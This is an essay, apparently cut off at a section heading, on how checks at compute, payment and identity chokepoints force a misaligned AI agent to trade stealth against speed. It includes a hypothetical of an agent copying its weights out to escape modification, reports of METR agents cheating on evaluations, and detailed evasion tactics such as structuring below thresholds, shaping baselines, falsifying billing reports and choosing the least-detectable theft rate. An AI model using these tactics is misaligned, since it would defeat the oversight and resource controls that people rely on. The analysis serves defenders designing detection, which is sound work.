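# Forcing a misaligned AI agent to choose between stealth and speed in acquiring resources

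## Misaligned agents, friction, and the argument for a forced choice

An AI agent is a software system, today usually built around a large language model, that plans and carries out an objective over many steps by browsing, writing code, sending messages or buying services. A misaligned agent pursues something its overseers do not want. To gain more resources, it would have to get them from others, such as a company that rents out servers, a bank or a person willing to run errands for pay. Many of these suppliers check identities, screen payments and limit how fast a new customer can spend. These checks do not reliably stop human fraudsters, and there is little reason to think they would stop a capable AI system. But they may still leave the agent with two bad options. It can take a little at a time and stay hidden, or take a lot at once and attract notice.

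*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) collects several definitions of misalignment. Some locate the fault in a system's goals, others in unintended behaviour that those goals produce. Thorstad observes that these definitions are so broad that a system that slightly overvalued situations in which people drink green tea would be misaligned. Arguments about catastrophe require a much worse agent, such as one that gives far too little weight to the disempowerment of humans. The argument about stealth and speed requires an agent somewhere in between, which need not seek world domination but will take money or computing power without permission and keep taking it while nobody objects.

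Saying that software chooses or hides uses the language of human motives. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026), a study of how outsiders might detect AI systems beyond human control, uses the same language as a convenient way to describe behaviour, without claiming that the systems have an inner life. The argument doesn't depend on their having one.

### Why almost any goal gives a reason to gather resources

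The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its standard form in 2012 and called it instrumental convergence. Some things raise an agent's chances of reaching its goal across a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Money and computing power are obvious candidates.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, puts the idea into decision theory. An agent moves through a tree of choices and chance events. At each point it has a set of lotteries (probability distributions over final outcomes) still open to it. An agent that maximises expected utility values a branch by the best lottery available there. If branch A leaves open everything that branch B does, plus something more, then A is at least as good as B whatever the agent's goals are, because the best lottery in B is also in A. Gaining extra money that nobody misses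 is an example, since the agent can always leave it unspent.

This argument depends on nobody missing the money. If taking it might get the agent shut down, doing so opens some options and closes others, and the agent's options with the money no longer include all its options without it. Tarsney proves more generally that no notion of power that could serve as a convergent goal ranks every pair of options. In many situations, then, instrumental convergence alone does not predict what an agent will do, though Tarsney thinks it predicts more for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power. Checks on resources matter for the same reason, because they make the agent give up some options to gain others when it would otherwise only gain them.

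Thorstad objects instead that it does not follow from resources being useful to an agent that the agent will pursue them, let alone pursue them regardless of the harm to others. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank, even with a guarantee of getting away with it, because of other values. Thorstad thinks language models have a good grasp of such values. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether, if told to cure cancer as fast as possible, it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research, the model declined for the right moral reasons.

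What a model says in conversation is weak evidence of how it will act during a hard task. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* discusses a study by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities. The study examined whether models could already start rogue deployments inside AI companies, meaning sets of AI agents that run autonomously without human knowledge or permission. METR found that agents "routinely attempted to cheat on our hardest evaluation tasks", often flagrantly. 80,000 Hours attributes this to developers training models to be very aggressive about solving a problem, or about convincing people that they have solved it, by any available means. Extra computing power is another such means, so a model with that habit can have a reason to take more than its share even without a larger plan.

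Thorstad's objection still counts against the claim that most advanced agents will try to disempower humanity. It weakens the argument about friction much less, because that argument is only about how checks affect an agent that is willing to take resources without permission.

### The resources and their chokepoints

Bollinger and colleagues write that a power-seeking agent would accumulate computing power, labour, finance, energy and physical infrastructure. In the near term, an agent operating on the internet would seek computing power, money, accounts and identities, and human helpers. To get each of these, it must usually go through a particular service, called a chokepoint.

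The agent cannot run without computing power. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal analysis of liability for AI agents, compares computing power to food, except that a person can turn only so much food into thought, while an agent with more computing power can run larger swarms with more memory and more steps of reasoning. To buy computing power, the agent can either copy its own weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) onto rented servers or pay a commercial provider to run a model for it, query by query, which engineers call inference. Bollinger and colleagues think the inference route deserves more attention than it gets, because it requires no theft of weights and customers can currently buy it under a pseudonym. But the most capable models run through a small number of cloud providers, and in their judgement the traffic to those providers is the most reliable structural point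 for detection.

Money passes through banks, card processors and cryptocurrency exchanges. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) defines an agent that keeps itself running by acquiring and spending funds, compute credits and paid services. Such an agent becomes self-funding once its expected revenue covers inference, storage and access to other software. Cryptocurrency makes this easier. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the two fields, finds that a wallet lets an agent trade and pay without waiting for a human to approve each step, but adds that agents can and do use conventional financial services through software too. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (2025) treats access to cryptocurrency as a dangerous capability in itself, because cryptocurrency is so easily exchanged for goods and services that acquiring it is nearly the same as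 acquiring resources in general.

Accounts and identities are a resource because suppliers of other resources ask for them. The chokepoint is whoever verifies them. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) proposes that payment firms extend the banking rule "know your customer" (KYC) to "know your agent". A firm would establish which legal person is behind an agent, what limits the agent operates under, and who can pause it or reverse its actions.

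Human helpers are available through online marketplaces, some of which already take orders from software. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026) describes an agent that posted a job, with no apparent human review, to deliver a specific item to a specific person in Barcelona at an exact time. The same study found five postings, made through automated channels, that offered cryptocurrency to people who would register on financial platforms and complete the identity check. This pattern is familiar from ordinary fraud, and a human fraudster may well have been behind the software. It connects the chokepoints, because an agent that can hire a person can rent that person's identity and use it to open the account that pays for the servers.

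Bollinger and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which an agent inside an AI laboratory learns that an upcoming evaluation may lead to its modification. Over several weeks it files legitimate-looking requests for more computing power, then uses compromised credentials to copy its weights to an outside cloud. By the time researchers notice the unusual consumption and try to isolate it, several copies are running elsewhere. The copies cover their costs from cryptocurrency accounts that the agent filled by automatically submitting reports to bug bounty programmes, which reward people for finding security flaws. The agent passes at least three gates (the laboratory's own allocation system, the cloud provider and the payment system), and none of them stops it, although each holds a trace of its activity.

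### Friction, and why a flat price forces no choice

Friction is any cost, delay, limit, check or record that a chokepoint imposes without reliably blocking the agent. Its five kinds differ in how they affect an agent in a hurry.

| Kind of friction | What the chokepoint does | Extra burden on fast taking |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Charges a fee or surcharge on each unit | None if the fee is flat |
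| Delay | Holds a purchase or transfer before it goes through | None if many requests can wait side by side |
| Cap on rate | Limits how much one account can take per day | Direct: going faster takes more accounts |
| Identity check | Demands proof of who the customer is | None alone; large in combination with a cap |
| Record | Logs who took what, and when | None alone; depends on who reads the log |

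Raising the price of computing power equally for fast and slow acquisition does not change which one an agent prefers. Suppose an agent needs R units at a price of p each. Having them within a week is worth F to the agent, and having them spread over a year is worth S. If a regulator adds 20% to the price of every unit, acquiring them quickly is worth F − 1.2pR and acquiring them slowly is worth S − 1.2pR. Both are less attractive than before, but the difference between them is still F − S.

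A flat 20% price increase could still affect an agent's choice of speed if acquiring resources quickly already cost more, say because rush capacity commands a premium. The increase would widen the cost gap, perhaps enough to make the agent slow down, but only because cost already rose with speed. A flat increase could also leave an agent with thin margins unable to sustain itself at any speed. An agent that earns $1.10 from each hour of computing can keep running if that hour costs $1, but not if it costs $1.20. For such an agent, this may be the more important effect.

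Similarly, a two-day hold on every transfer delays the whole schedule by only two days if the agent files all its requests at once. The hold is more effective when each step has to wait for the one before, or when someone uses the two days to review the requests.

Caps make it harder to acquire resources quickly than slowly, particularly when combined with identity checks. Suppose a provider lets each new account use 10 units a day, and the agent wants 1,000 units. With one account, this takes 100 days. To do it in a day, the agent needs 100 accounts and has to pass 100 identity checks. Each check is equally hard to pass however fast the agent goes, but the cap means that a faster agent needs more accounts and so has to pass more checks.

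In general, the worth of taking a fixed quantity at rate r is

V(r) − K(r) − q(r) × L

where V(r) is the value of getting the resources at that rate, K(r) is what the agent pays in money and trouble, q(r) is the chance that someone detects the taking, and L is what the agent loses if they do. A flat surcharge adds the same amount to K at every rate and drops out of the comparison. A choice between stealth and speed exists only if K or q rises with r.

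Actual proposals tend to combine several kinds of friction. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that cloud providers verify the identity of customers whose use exceeds a set threshold, ask them to document their projects, log their usage under that identity, and refuse unverified customers anything above the threshold. These measures amount to an identity check, a record and something close to a cap. The identity requirements don't apply below the threshold, so the agent has an obvious reason to stay below it, or to split a large workload among many accounts that each stay below it, a tactic banks call structuring.

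### The covert adversary

All of this assumes that the agent wants to avoid detection. Cryptographers call such an opponent a covert adversary. *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (Aumann and Lindell, 2010) studies computations that several mutually distrustful parties carry out together on private data. Earlier work had mostly assumed either a semi-honest party, which follows the rules but tries to learn what it can from the messages, or a malicious party, which may do anything. Protecting against a malicious party takes a lot of computation. Aumann and Lindell thought many real opponents, in business and diplomacy for example, resemble neither, because they will cheat if they can get away with it but do not want to be caught. For AI agents, the term means an agent that breaks the rules only when detection is unlikely.

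Aumann and Lindell guarantee only a chance of catching such an opponent. They define a deterrence factor ε, greater than 0 and at most 1. If a cheating strategy succeeds with probability p, the honest parties catch it with probability at least ε × p. Cheating can still succeed, but their protocols are much more efficient than ones that rule it out. In their main construction, one party sends several scrambled copies of the computation, and the other opens all but one to check that they are in order. Three copies, with a matching precaution on the inputs, give a deterrence factor of one half, and ten give about nine tenths.

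Whether a given ε is enough depends on what the cheater stands to gain and lose. For an agent that weighs outcomes by their expected value, cheating fails to pay when the chance of detection times the penalty exceeds the gain:

q × L > G

With a one-in-five chance of detection (q = 0.2), the penalty L must be more than five times the gain G. If detection also strips the agent of what it took, the condition loosens to q × L > (1 − q) × G, and the penalty need only be more than four times the gain. Aumann and Lindell draw the same distinction among their definitions, and remark that a bank robber who may keep the money after arrest has less reason to refrain. Similarly, a cloud provider that closes a suspicious account but leaves the agent its earnings and copied weights imposes a rather small penalty.

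The penalty for a misaligned agent would presumably be shutdown or retraining, along with the loss of everything it had gathered and of its chance to reach its goal later. That is a heavy loss for an agent with good prospects, but close to nothing for one that expects to be replaced next month whatever it does, and no realistic q will deter an agent in that position. Bollinger and colleagues' hypothetical agent, which faces an evaluation that may end in its modification, is at least partly in that position. The covert adversary therefore describes only some misaligned agents. An agent with little to lose will go fast, and the defender must then be able to react in time.

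The evidence also differs. In the cryptographic setting, the parties agree on a protocol and can check a cheater's messages against it. A bank or cloud provider has no such protocol and has to judge from purchases and logins, which honest customers also produce.

### The argument in five premises

The argument for a forced choice runs as follows.

1. A misaligned agent that gathers resources must use channels that somebody monitors.
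2. In a monitored channel, faster taking is easier to detect than slower taking.
3. The agent cannot escape this by splitting its activity among many accounts, providers or copies of itself.
4. Slow taking is worse for the agent than unobserved fast taking would be.
5. Defenders can watch for both fast and slow taking.

Therefore friction is valuable mainly because it forces the agent to choose between stealth and speed.

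The argument would fail differently depending on which of its assumptions is false. If the agent has an unmonitored source of supply, or can freely split its activity, it doesn't have to choose, because it can acquire a lot quickly without standing out. If it loses nothing by waiting, the choice is easy, and friction only makes it acquire resources more slowly. And if defenders watch only for sudden large purchases, the agent has a clear reason to choose slow acquisition, which they won't detect.

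The premises also don't support the word "mainly" in the conclusion. They support the view that friction helps defenders by forcing a choice, but showing that it helps mainly in this way would require a comparison with friction's other effects, such as depriving an agent with thin margins of resources or leaving a trail for investigators.

### Whether the agent must use monitored channels

*Contradictory tasks of rogue AI*, by the forum writer avturchin, argues that an escaped AI system has three tasks that interfere with each other: hiding, improving itself, and accumulating resources. Large training runs would make the system easier to observe, as would a growing stock of money, allies and machines. The system could alternate between hiding and growing, but that takes time, and rival AI projects would keep advancing meanwhile.

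A commenter objected that large training runs are easy to keep secret. Several well-funded start-ups, including Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines, had released no details of theirs. avturchin conceded the point but answered that the firms supplying their data centres presumably know who the customers are. That answer seems right, within limits. The premise that such activity is "monitored" requires only that somebody at the chokepoint can see it, even if the public cannot. It holds as long as an agent cannot find a data-centre provider that does not care what its customers are doing.

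A 2024 forum exchange discussed whether defenders could stop AI systems that copy themselves and fund their own operation. One participant argued that such systems would become easier to detect and shut down as they gained more labour. This participant expected them to get money from crime and then buy computing power legally, and thought the crime would be hard to stop but the purchases relatively easy. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, doubted that the purchases would be so easy to stop. Defenders would have to prevent people from buying or renting ordinary servers with eight Nvidia H100s, the usual data-centre AI chip of the time, which he thought could be quite difficult. Greenblatt was uncertain whether legal or illegal acquisition would serve a rogue agent better. Another commenter reported renting three such servers the previous week without any identity check.

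Greenblatt estimated that the agent would need eight to twelve servers with eight H100 chips each, guessing that a large model's compressed weights might take up 5 terabytes. Each server has 640 gigabytes of memory on its chips, so eight would barely hold the model. The servers might not need a special high-speed network. Another participant considered a model of about 10 terabytes on 20 servers. For each token, or fragment of text, one server must send the next about 32 kilobytes, so an ordinary link of one gigabyte per second could carry at most about 30,000 tokens a second, and perhaps half that in practice. At 15,000 tokens a second, the chips would run at 20 to 25% of capacity. The participant called this borderline and noted that other model designs or a spottier connection could make the limit quite harsh.

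These were quick estimates based on guessed model sizes, and hardware has changed since, but they still give a rough sense of the scale involved. An agent needed about as much equipment to run one copy of a large model as a small AI start-up rents, and an order of that size does not stand out.

One participant made the most detailed case against closing the market, arguing that an agent with money could acquire, run and hide chips without superhuman ability. It could recruit people to buy graphics cards in shops, take deliveries through intermediaries, or have someone set up a sham AI company. Large numbers of chips were already spread around the world untracked, and if one group of countries confiscated them, others could adopt laxer rules to attract the business. Many operators of shared data centres would ask few questions, and the agent could also set up small installations in ordinary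 office buildings, where their power use would be hard to trace. If it organised itself into dozens or hundreds of separate cells, police might never find them all.

But the same participant accepted that the world could probably shut rogue agents out of most of the chip supply, and that their position would worsen over time as manufacturers handled newer chips with more care. They would not get hold of 5% of all AI chips, or match a well-resourced legitimate company. The participant claimed only that shutting down every rogue operation might be quite tough, even if the world made a concerted effort. The two sides were therefore closer on scale than their opening statements suggest. An agent can get small amounts of computing power without passing anyone who checks, but mostly can't get large amounts that way.

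Theft complicates this a little because it avoids every check that depends on a purchase. One commenter in a related discussion thought that an agent good enough at hacking could take over a large share of the machines on the internet and have more computing power than the AI companies. Theft is still partly monitored, because the owner of a hijacked server has bills and logs.

Bollinger and colleagues identify two trends that have opposite effects on the premise. As agents move from cloud services to mixed arrangements and then to machines their operators own outright, outsiders can observe less of what they do. Meanwhile, the most capable systems rely increasingly on long reasoning at the time of use, which takes a lot of computing power and runs through a few large providers. An agent that runs a modest model on its own hardware can therefore stay hidden, but one that uses the best available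 reasoning has to keep returning to a provider that logs its traffic, even if the account is under a false name.

The evidence on money is similarly mixed. A public blockchain records every transfer, but no one screens who uses it. The survey of cryptocurrency and AI lists as an attraction that such systems can treat payments by agents and people the same way. Bollinger and colleagues expect that blockchain analysis and odd billing patterns could reveal an agent's finances. This is the kind of monitoring the premise requires, provided someone does the analysis.

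The premise does not apply to a second threat that Bollinger and colleagues describe, which they consider the nearer one. In this case, an institution gives an agent wide access to its procurement, logistics or budgets, and the agent goes beyond what anyone intended. Such an agent does not need to acquire anything. All its access is authorised, so a check on customers at a bank or cloud provider never affects it. The closest equivalent of a chokepoint is the institution's own system for approving spending, which the agent may be operating.

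An agent that does have to acquire resources can get only a certain amount without using monitored channels, and that amount depends on how many untracked chips, careless landlords and willing helpers there are. Below that limit, the agent can run a few copies, earn some money and persist, but it can't grow fast and doesn't need to hide especially well. Defenders who want to force a choice between stealth and speed have to keep the limit low. For computing power, this mostly means dealing with the small rental firms and second-hand chips that proposals aimed at the largest cloud customers don't cover.

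## Why taking resources faster is easier to detect

Once an agent uses a monitored channel, the argument depends on its second premise, that taking resources faster makes the agent easier to detect. A small statistical model supports this premise, but also shows that a patient agent can end up with more resources than a hasty one.

Suppose a company rents graphics processors (GPUs) from a cloud provider, and an agent inside the company runs its own work at the company's expense. Honest use varies from day to day around a baseline the provider knows, with a standard deviation of σ = 100 GPU-hours, so about two days in three fall within 100 GPU-hours of the baseline. The agent takes an extra δ GPU-hours a day for n days through a single account.

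Over n days the theft adds up to nδ. Honest variation adds up more slowly, because high days partly cancel low ones, and the standard deviation of the n-day total is only σ√n. The theft therefore stands out from the noise by

nδ / (σ√n) = δ√n / σ

standard deviations. If the agent wants to keep this below some level c, it can take at most cσ√n in total. With c = 1, that means 100 GPU-hours in one day, 1,000 in 100 days, or 10,000 in 10,000 days. A hundred times the time buys ten times the take. At c = 1 the agent is fairly safe but not invisible. A provider that accepts a 5% risk of accusing an honest customer would catch it about 26% of the time.

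An agent taking a given quantity of resources is more likely to be detected if it takes them faster. If it takes a total of R at a rate of r per day, it stands out from the noise by √(R × r) / σ standard deviations, where σ is the standard deviation of the daily noise. If σ is 100 GPU-hours, taking 10,000 GPU-hours at 100 a day puts the agent 10 standard deviations above the noise, which any competent monitor would catch. Taking the same amount at 1 a day puts it only 1 standard deviation above, but takes 27 years. The agent has to slow down fourfold to become half as visible.

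In the model, each day's variation in honest use is independent of the previous day's, but real workloads have busy and quiet periods. If honest use stayed high or low for ten days at a time, the noise in total use over a long period would be about three times larger, and so would the amount the agent could hide.

### The square-root law for messages and for stolen computing

The best-known version of this result comes from radio. In *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels*, Bash, Goeckel and Towsley (2012) consider a sender, Alice, who wants to transmit to a receiver, Bob, without a warden, Willie, detecting the transmission. Willie can wrongly accuse Alice when she is silent, with probability α, or miss her when she transmits, with probability β. A warden who ignores the evidence and guesses has α + β = 1, so Alice counts as hidden if she keeps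 α + β very close to 1.

Bash and colleagues proved that over n uses of the channel, Alice can send a number of bits proportional to √n and stay hidden. If the number of bits she tries to send grows faster than √n, then as n grows, either Willie almost surely detects her or Bob can't read the message reliably. Willie can enforce this limit with just a meter that measures average power.

The proof assumes that the noise is independent from one use of the channel to the next and normally distributed with constant variance. It also assumes that Alice and Bob share a codebook that Willie doesn't have, and that Alice knows a minimum level for Willie's noise. If she doesn't know this minimum, she has to be more cautious, so her total grows more slowly than √n.

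The square root appears because the evidence in each observation grows with the square of the change. If the agent halves its daily take, the provider gets a quarter as much evidence each day. The agent can then continue four times as long before the provider has the same amount of evidence, so the agent takes twice as much in total.

A closer match to an agent that takes computing power is Jiang, Nain and Towsley (2020), in *Covert Cycle Stealing in a Single FIFO Server*. Here Willie sends jobs to a server, and Alice slips in jobs of her own. She might run the data centre and resell capacity that Willie has paid for, or she might have installed malware on his home computer. The paper makes seven assumptions:

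- Willie's jobs arrive at random, at a steady average rate.
- The running times of all jobs are independent of one another.
- Both sides know how those running times are distributed.
- The server handles jobs in order of arrival.
- Once one of Alice's jobs starts, nothing can interrupt it.
- Willie sees only when his own jobs arrive and finish.
- Alice sees the arrivals and departures of his jobs and hers.

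Alice waits until Willie's queue empties and then, with a small probability, inserts one job. Willie can notice only if his next job arrives before hers finishes, which makes his job seem to take too long. Over n busy periods (stretches in which the server always has some of Willie's work), she can run a number of jobs proportional to √n without detection, provided that her jobs are on average less than twice as long as his. If hers are four times as long, the number falls to the order of the fourth root of n. Over 10,000 busy periods, ignoring constants, she could run 10 of these longer jobs, compared with 100 of the shorter ones.

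The fifth assumption matters most for defenders. Jiang and colleagues point out that if Willie's jobs could interrupt Alice's, she could run hers in the server's idle time and never delay him. The square-root limit would then no longer apply, and she could use all the spare capacity. Cloud systems routinely interrupt low-priority work, so a monitor that only checks whether customers get good service could realistically miss her. A defender who measures the server's activity would see it running when it should be idle.

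In the newest version of the problem, the server's operator is the one cheating. *Fundamental Limits of Covert queueing under Busy-Period Observations* (Sahithi, Yardi and Ravi, 2026) assumes that the operator reports to Willie after each busy period, giving either the number of jobs served or the length of the period. Earlier work had shown that √n extra jobs could be hidden when the report gives the number of jobs, but had found a way to hide only a constant number when it gives the length. The paper proves that the maximum number of extra jobs that can be hidden is of order √n in both cases.

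They also worked out the constant in front of √n, which lets us calculate how many jobs the operator can hide. If a server is busy half the time and Willie receives job counts for 10,000 busy periods, covering about 20,000 honest jobs, the operator can add about 49 jobs while keeping the sum of Willie's two error probabilities at 90% or more. With a hundred times as many busy periods, the operator could hide about 490. Sahithi and colleagues argue that job counts never let the operator hide more than durations do, so a customer who can demand only one kind of report should ask for the counts.

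### A test that runs every day

So far we have assumed that the watcher knows which n days to check. A real provider does not know whether or when a theft has started, and has to decide each day whether to raise an alarm.

The simplest rule is to judge each day's use separately. If the provider tolerates one false alarm every 1,000 days, it can raise an alarm whenever use exceeds the baseline by about 309 GPU-hours. An agent that takes 100 GPU-hours a day would go undetected for 55 days on average and collect about 5,500 GPU-hours, because the provider doesn't combine evidence across days.

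CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", accumulates evidence across days. Each day the provider calculates how much more likely that day's use would be with a theft under way than without one, and takes the logarithm of the ratio as a score. For a suspected theft of 100 GPU-hours a day, the score is the day's excess over the baseline divided by 100, minus one half. A day 150 GPU-hours above the baseline scores +1, and a day 80 below it scores −1.3. The provider adds up the scores, resets the sum to zero whenever it would go negative, and raises an alarm when it crosses a threshold. The score averages −0.5 on days without theft, so the sum keeps falling back to zero, but during a theft of the suspected size it averages +0.5 and the sum climbs towards the threshold.

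*Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, a 2021 survey by Xie, Zou and colleagues, illustrates this with simulated data whose average rises by a tenth of a standard deviation after the 500th observation. The change is not visible in a plot of the data. CUSUM with a threshold of 2 raised an alarm 60 observations after the change. That was a single run, and its delay was much shorter than the average at that threshold, which is well over 200 observations. A threshold of 1 would have detected the change sooner but also raised a false alarm at observation 112.

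For any permitted rate of false alarms, no other rule has a shorter average delay in the worst case. The textbook approximation for that delay is

2σ² ln(γ) / δ²

where γ is the average time between false alarms and ln is the natural logarithm. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026), which applies CUSUM to the output of language models, offers a simple way to read formulas of this kind. To keep false alarms γ days apart, the detector must gather ln(γ) units of evidence before it stops. In the GPU example each day of theft supplies δ²/(2σ²) units on average, and the delay is one number divided by the other.

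Multiplying the delay by δ gives the total the agent takes before the alarm, 2σ² ln(γ)/δ. With γ = 1,000 days and δ = 100, the alarm comes after about 14 days, when the agent has taken 1,400 GPU-hours. With δ = 10, it comes after about 1,400 days and 14,000 GPU-hours. Under this formula, an agent that goes ten times slower gets ten times as much before the alarm, and it could take any amount by going slowly enough.

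But the second pair of figures can't be right. Even with no theft, the test raises a false alarm every 1,000 days on average, and theft can only bring the alarm forward, so the average wait cannot be 1,400 days. The approximation describes theft at a fixed rate as false alarms become extremely rare. It becomes inaccurate when the agent picks a rate that is small for the γ the provider uses.

### How much a patient agent gets

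Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2025), in *Quickest Change Detection in Continuous-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, study an agent of this kind, which knows γ and sets its rate accordingly. They start from exact formulas for a process that the provider watches continuously. If h is the alarm threshold, then

γ = (2σ²/δ²) × (e^h − h − 1)

average delay = (2σ²/δ²) × (e^(−h) + h − 1)

The first equation determines h, and the second then gives the delay. For σ = 100 and γ = 1,000 days, the results differ a lot from the textbook approximation when the agent takes resources more slowly.

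| Extra GPU-hours a day | Days to alarm, exact | Total take, exact | Total take, textbook approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10.5 | 1,050 | 1,400 |
| 30 | 65 | 1,950 | 4,600 |
| 10 | 243 | 2,430 | 14,000 |
| 3 | 578 | 1,730 | 46,000 |
| 1 | 819 | 820 | 138,000 |

The agent collects the most in total by stealing about 10 GPU-hours a day. At that rate it collects 2.3 times as much as at 100 a day, but takes 23 times as long. If it steals even more slowly, its total falls, because an alarm will eventually go off even if the theft contributes almost nothing to it.

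This result is still uncomfortable for the defender, because a provider that gets good at catching sudden jumps pushes the agent towards a slower rate, at which it takes more in total before anyone reacts. Whether the agent can wait 243 days depends on its deadlines, which the statistics don't account for.

Ramtin and colleagues show that the most damaging rate is of the order of σ/√γ and that the total damage at that rate is of the order of σ√γ. In the GPU example, the maximum total is about 0.77 × σ√γ. This is the same square-root law, with the time between false alarms replacing the length of the theft. If the provider accepted a false alarm per customer every 100 days instead of every 1,000, the agent's best total would fall from about 2,430 GPU-hours to about 770. But a provider with 10,000 customers would then get a hundred false alarms a day instead of ten.

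Continuous monitoring is an idealisation, since bills and usage logs usually come as daily or hourly totals. In *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2026) extended the analysis to separate observations, which are harder to analyse because the sum can jump past the threshold instead of touching it. They proved that for bell-curve and exponential data this overshoot becomes negligible as the theft shrinks, so formulas of the same form hold in the limit. The damage again peaks at the boundary between detectable and covert behaviour.

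The table makes the provider's detection look better than it is in two ways. The calculation treats the alarm as the end of the theft, and it includes alarms that are barely distinguishable from false ones. At 1 GPU-hour a day, the alarm comes after 819 days, but a false alarm would have come at around 1,000 days anyway. Ramtin and colleagues call an adversary covert when the delay is of the same order as the time between false alarms, because the detector is then useless. The alarm helps only if somebody investigates it well enough to find a theft of 1 GPU-hour a day. If staff have learned to dismiss alarms, the agent carries on, and the decline in the lower rows disappears.

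The table also assumes that the provider has tuned the test to the agent's actual rate. A provider that expects 100 GPU-hours a day and faces an agent taking 10 would wait about 437 days on average to detect it, and lose about 4,400 GPU-hours instead of 2,430. A test tuned to 10 a day would need about 21 days to catch an agent taking 100, twice as long as a correctly tuned test. The provider could reduce these delays by running several tests with different settings side by side, but this would produce more false alarms.

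### Where the square-root law fails

The law depends heavily on the watcher knowing what normal use looks like. *Covert Communication with Finite Blocklength in AWGN Channels* (2017) cites several proofs that a sender can communicate covertly at a constant positive rate if the watcher is unsure how strong the noise is. Similarly, if a provider knows the baseline only to within 5 GPU-hours a day, the agent can take 5 a day indefinitely, because no amount of data will let the provider distinguish the theft from a small error in its baseline.

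Growth in a customer's use makes slow taking much harder to detect. Suppose a customer uses 1,000 GPU-hours a day and the provider expects that to rise by between 10% and 30% over the year. If honest use rises by only 10%, the agent can gradually increase what it takes from zero to 200 GPU-hours a day by the end of the year without pushing total use above the expected range. It would take about 36,500 GPU-hours over the year, fifteen times the most it could take before an alarm in the earlier example. Many customers of AI computing grow far less predictably than this, so a test built on a fixed baseline gives them very little protection against slow taking.

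A baseline can also have the wrong shape. *Online Diversion Detection in Nuclear Fuel Cycles via Multimodal Observations* (Yılmaz, Hou and Hero, 2016) simulated uranium diversion and found that CUSUM performed poorly when it fitted a single bell curve to a mixture of six kinds of customer order.

The agent may be able to shape the baseline. It can start taking resources before the provider begins to measure, so that the theft looks like normal use. It can also add variation. An agent that schedules a company's honest workloads could bunch them up on some days and leave other days empty. If this doubled σ, the agent could hide twice as much. Radio engineers call this friendly jamming. *Fundamental Scaling Laws of Covert Communication in the Presence of Block Fading* (2024), reviewing earlier work, notes that a helper who makes noise raises the number of bits a sender can hide.

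False records do even more damage. *Byzantine Fault Tolerant Distributed Quickest Change Detection* (2013) considers a monitor that runs CUSUM on reports from several sensors, one of which an attacker controls. The detection delay grows with the logarithm of γ when every sensor is honest, but in proportion to γ when one sensor is dishonest and uses a simple attack. An agent that works inside a company's billing or logging system could send false reports in the same way, so a provider should prefer meters that the agent cannot write to.

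Sometimes the law holds but doesn't matter, because the agent needs very little. In the GPU example, an agent that needs 100 GPU-hours once can take them in a single afternoon and stand out by only one standard deviation. *LPD Communication* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) uses a definition that fits this case: a transmission is covert if it probably ends before the warden's running test raises an alarm. Under this definition, even a fast theft can be covert if it is short. At 100 GPU-hours a day, the alarm takes 10.5 days on average, so an agent that stops after three days has a good chance of finishing before the alarm.

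An agent can also gain more from stealing one password, or one copy of a model's weights, than from skimming small numbers of GPU-hours for a year. A monitor that looks for a change in average use is poorly suited to detecting a single valuable theft.

### What a cap on rate adds

A cap applies whether or not anyone is suspicious. It needs no baseline and raises no false alarms, so it is attractive where detection is weak.

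The clearest example concerns the theft of model weights. MIRI, a research institute that works on the risks of advanced AI, considers this problem in *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026). The paper assumes an international agreement on AI under which inspectors monitor the official cables of a data centre whose owner, a covert adversary, may smuggle data out through hidden channels. It proposes that the inspectors limit the total leakage to a few kilobits per second instead of trying to block every leak.

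Under a cap of 5 kilobits per second, moving a model with 70 billion parameters takes about three and a half years. At 8 bits per parameter, the weights come to 560 billion bits, which take 112 million seconds to send. Over an ordinary connection of one gigabit per second, the same file takes less than ten minutes, so the theft could be over before anyone looked at a log. With the cap, it has to go undetected through years of inspections. A 5-terabyte model, Greenblatt's guess at the size of a large one, would take about 250 years.

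Tolerating the small leak also saves money. MIRI estimates that metal enclosures, jammers, sensors and surprise inspections could keep leaks under the cap for less than 1% of the cost of the computers they protect. That estimate comes from a three-week survey of the literature, and nobody has yet built the system and attacked it. Published experiments collected by MIRI show how much leakage the system would have to suppress. One team used sound to send 17 megabits per second through 63.5 millimetres of steel, fast enough to carry out the 70-billion-parameter model in about nine hours. Another sent 100 kilobits per second from ordinary memory chips through a 15-centimetre concrete wall. Any channel the defender overlooks could let data out faster than the cap allows.

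Caps and detection partly make up for each other's weaknesses. Under a cap of r a day, an agent can take at most r × n in n days. Under detection alone, the most it can take grows as cσ√n, which is looser than the cap at first and stricter later. With r = 10, c = 1 and σ = 100, the cap is the tighter limit for the first 100 days, and detection is tighter after that. So a cap helps most against the quick, one-off thefts that a statistical test is worst at catching.

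The cap is hard to set. To constrain the patient agent in the GPU example, it would have to be less than 10 GPU-hours above the baseline. Honest use varies by 100 GPU-hours, so a cap that tight would stop the honest customer on nearly half of all days. Even a cap 30 GPU-hours above the baseline would stop the customer on 38% of days, and the agent could still take GPU-hours at its best rate. A provider that wants to keep its customers will set the cap far higher, probably several hundred GPU-hours above the baseline. A cap that high stops only the crudest thefts, and an agent with more than one account can get around it.

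MIRI's cap can be tight because nobody has a legitimate reason to send data through a cooling pipe. Some ordinary channels, such as outgoing traffic from the servers that store model weights, also have few legitimate uses, so a low cap there would inconvenience few people. But a low cap would not protect a password, which can be sent in a fraction of a second at 5 kilobits per second.

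## Splitting the taking across many accounts and copies

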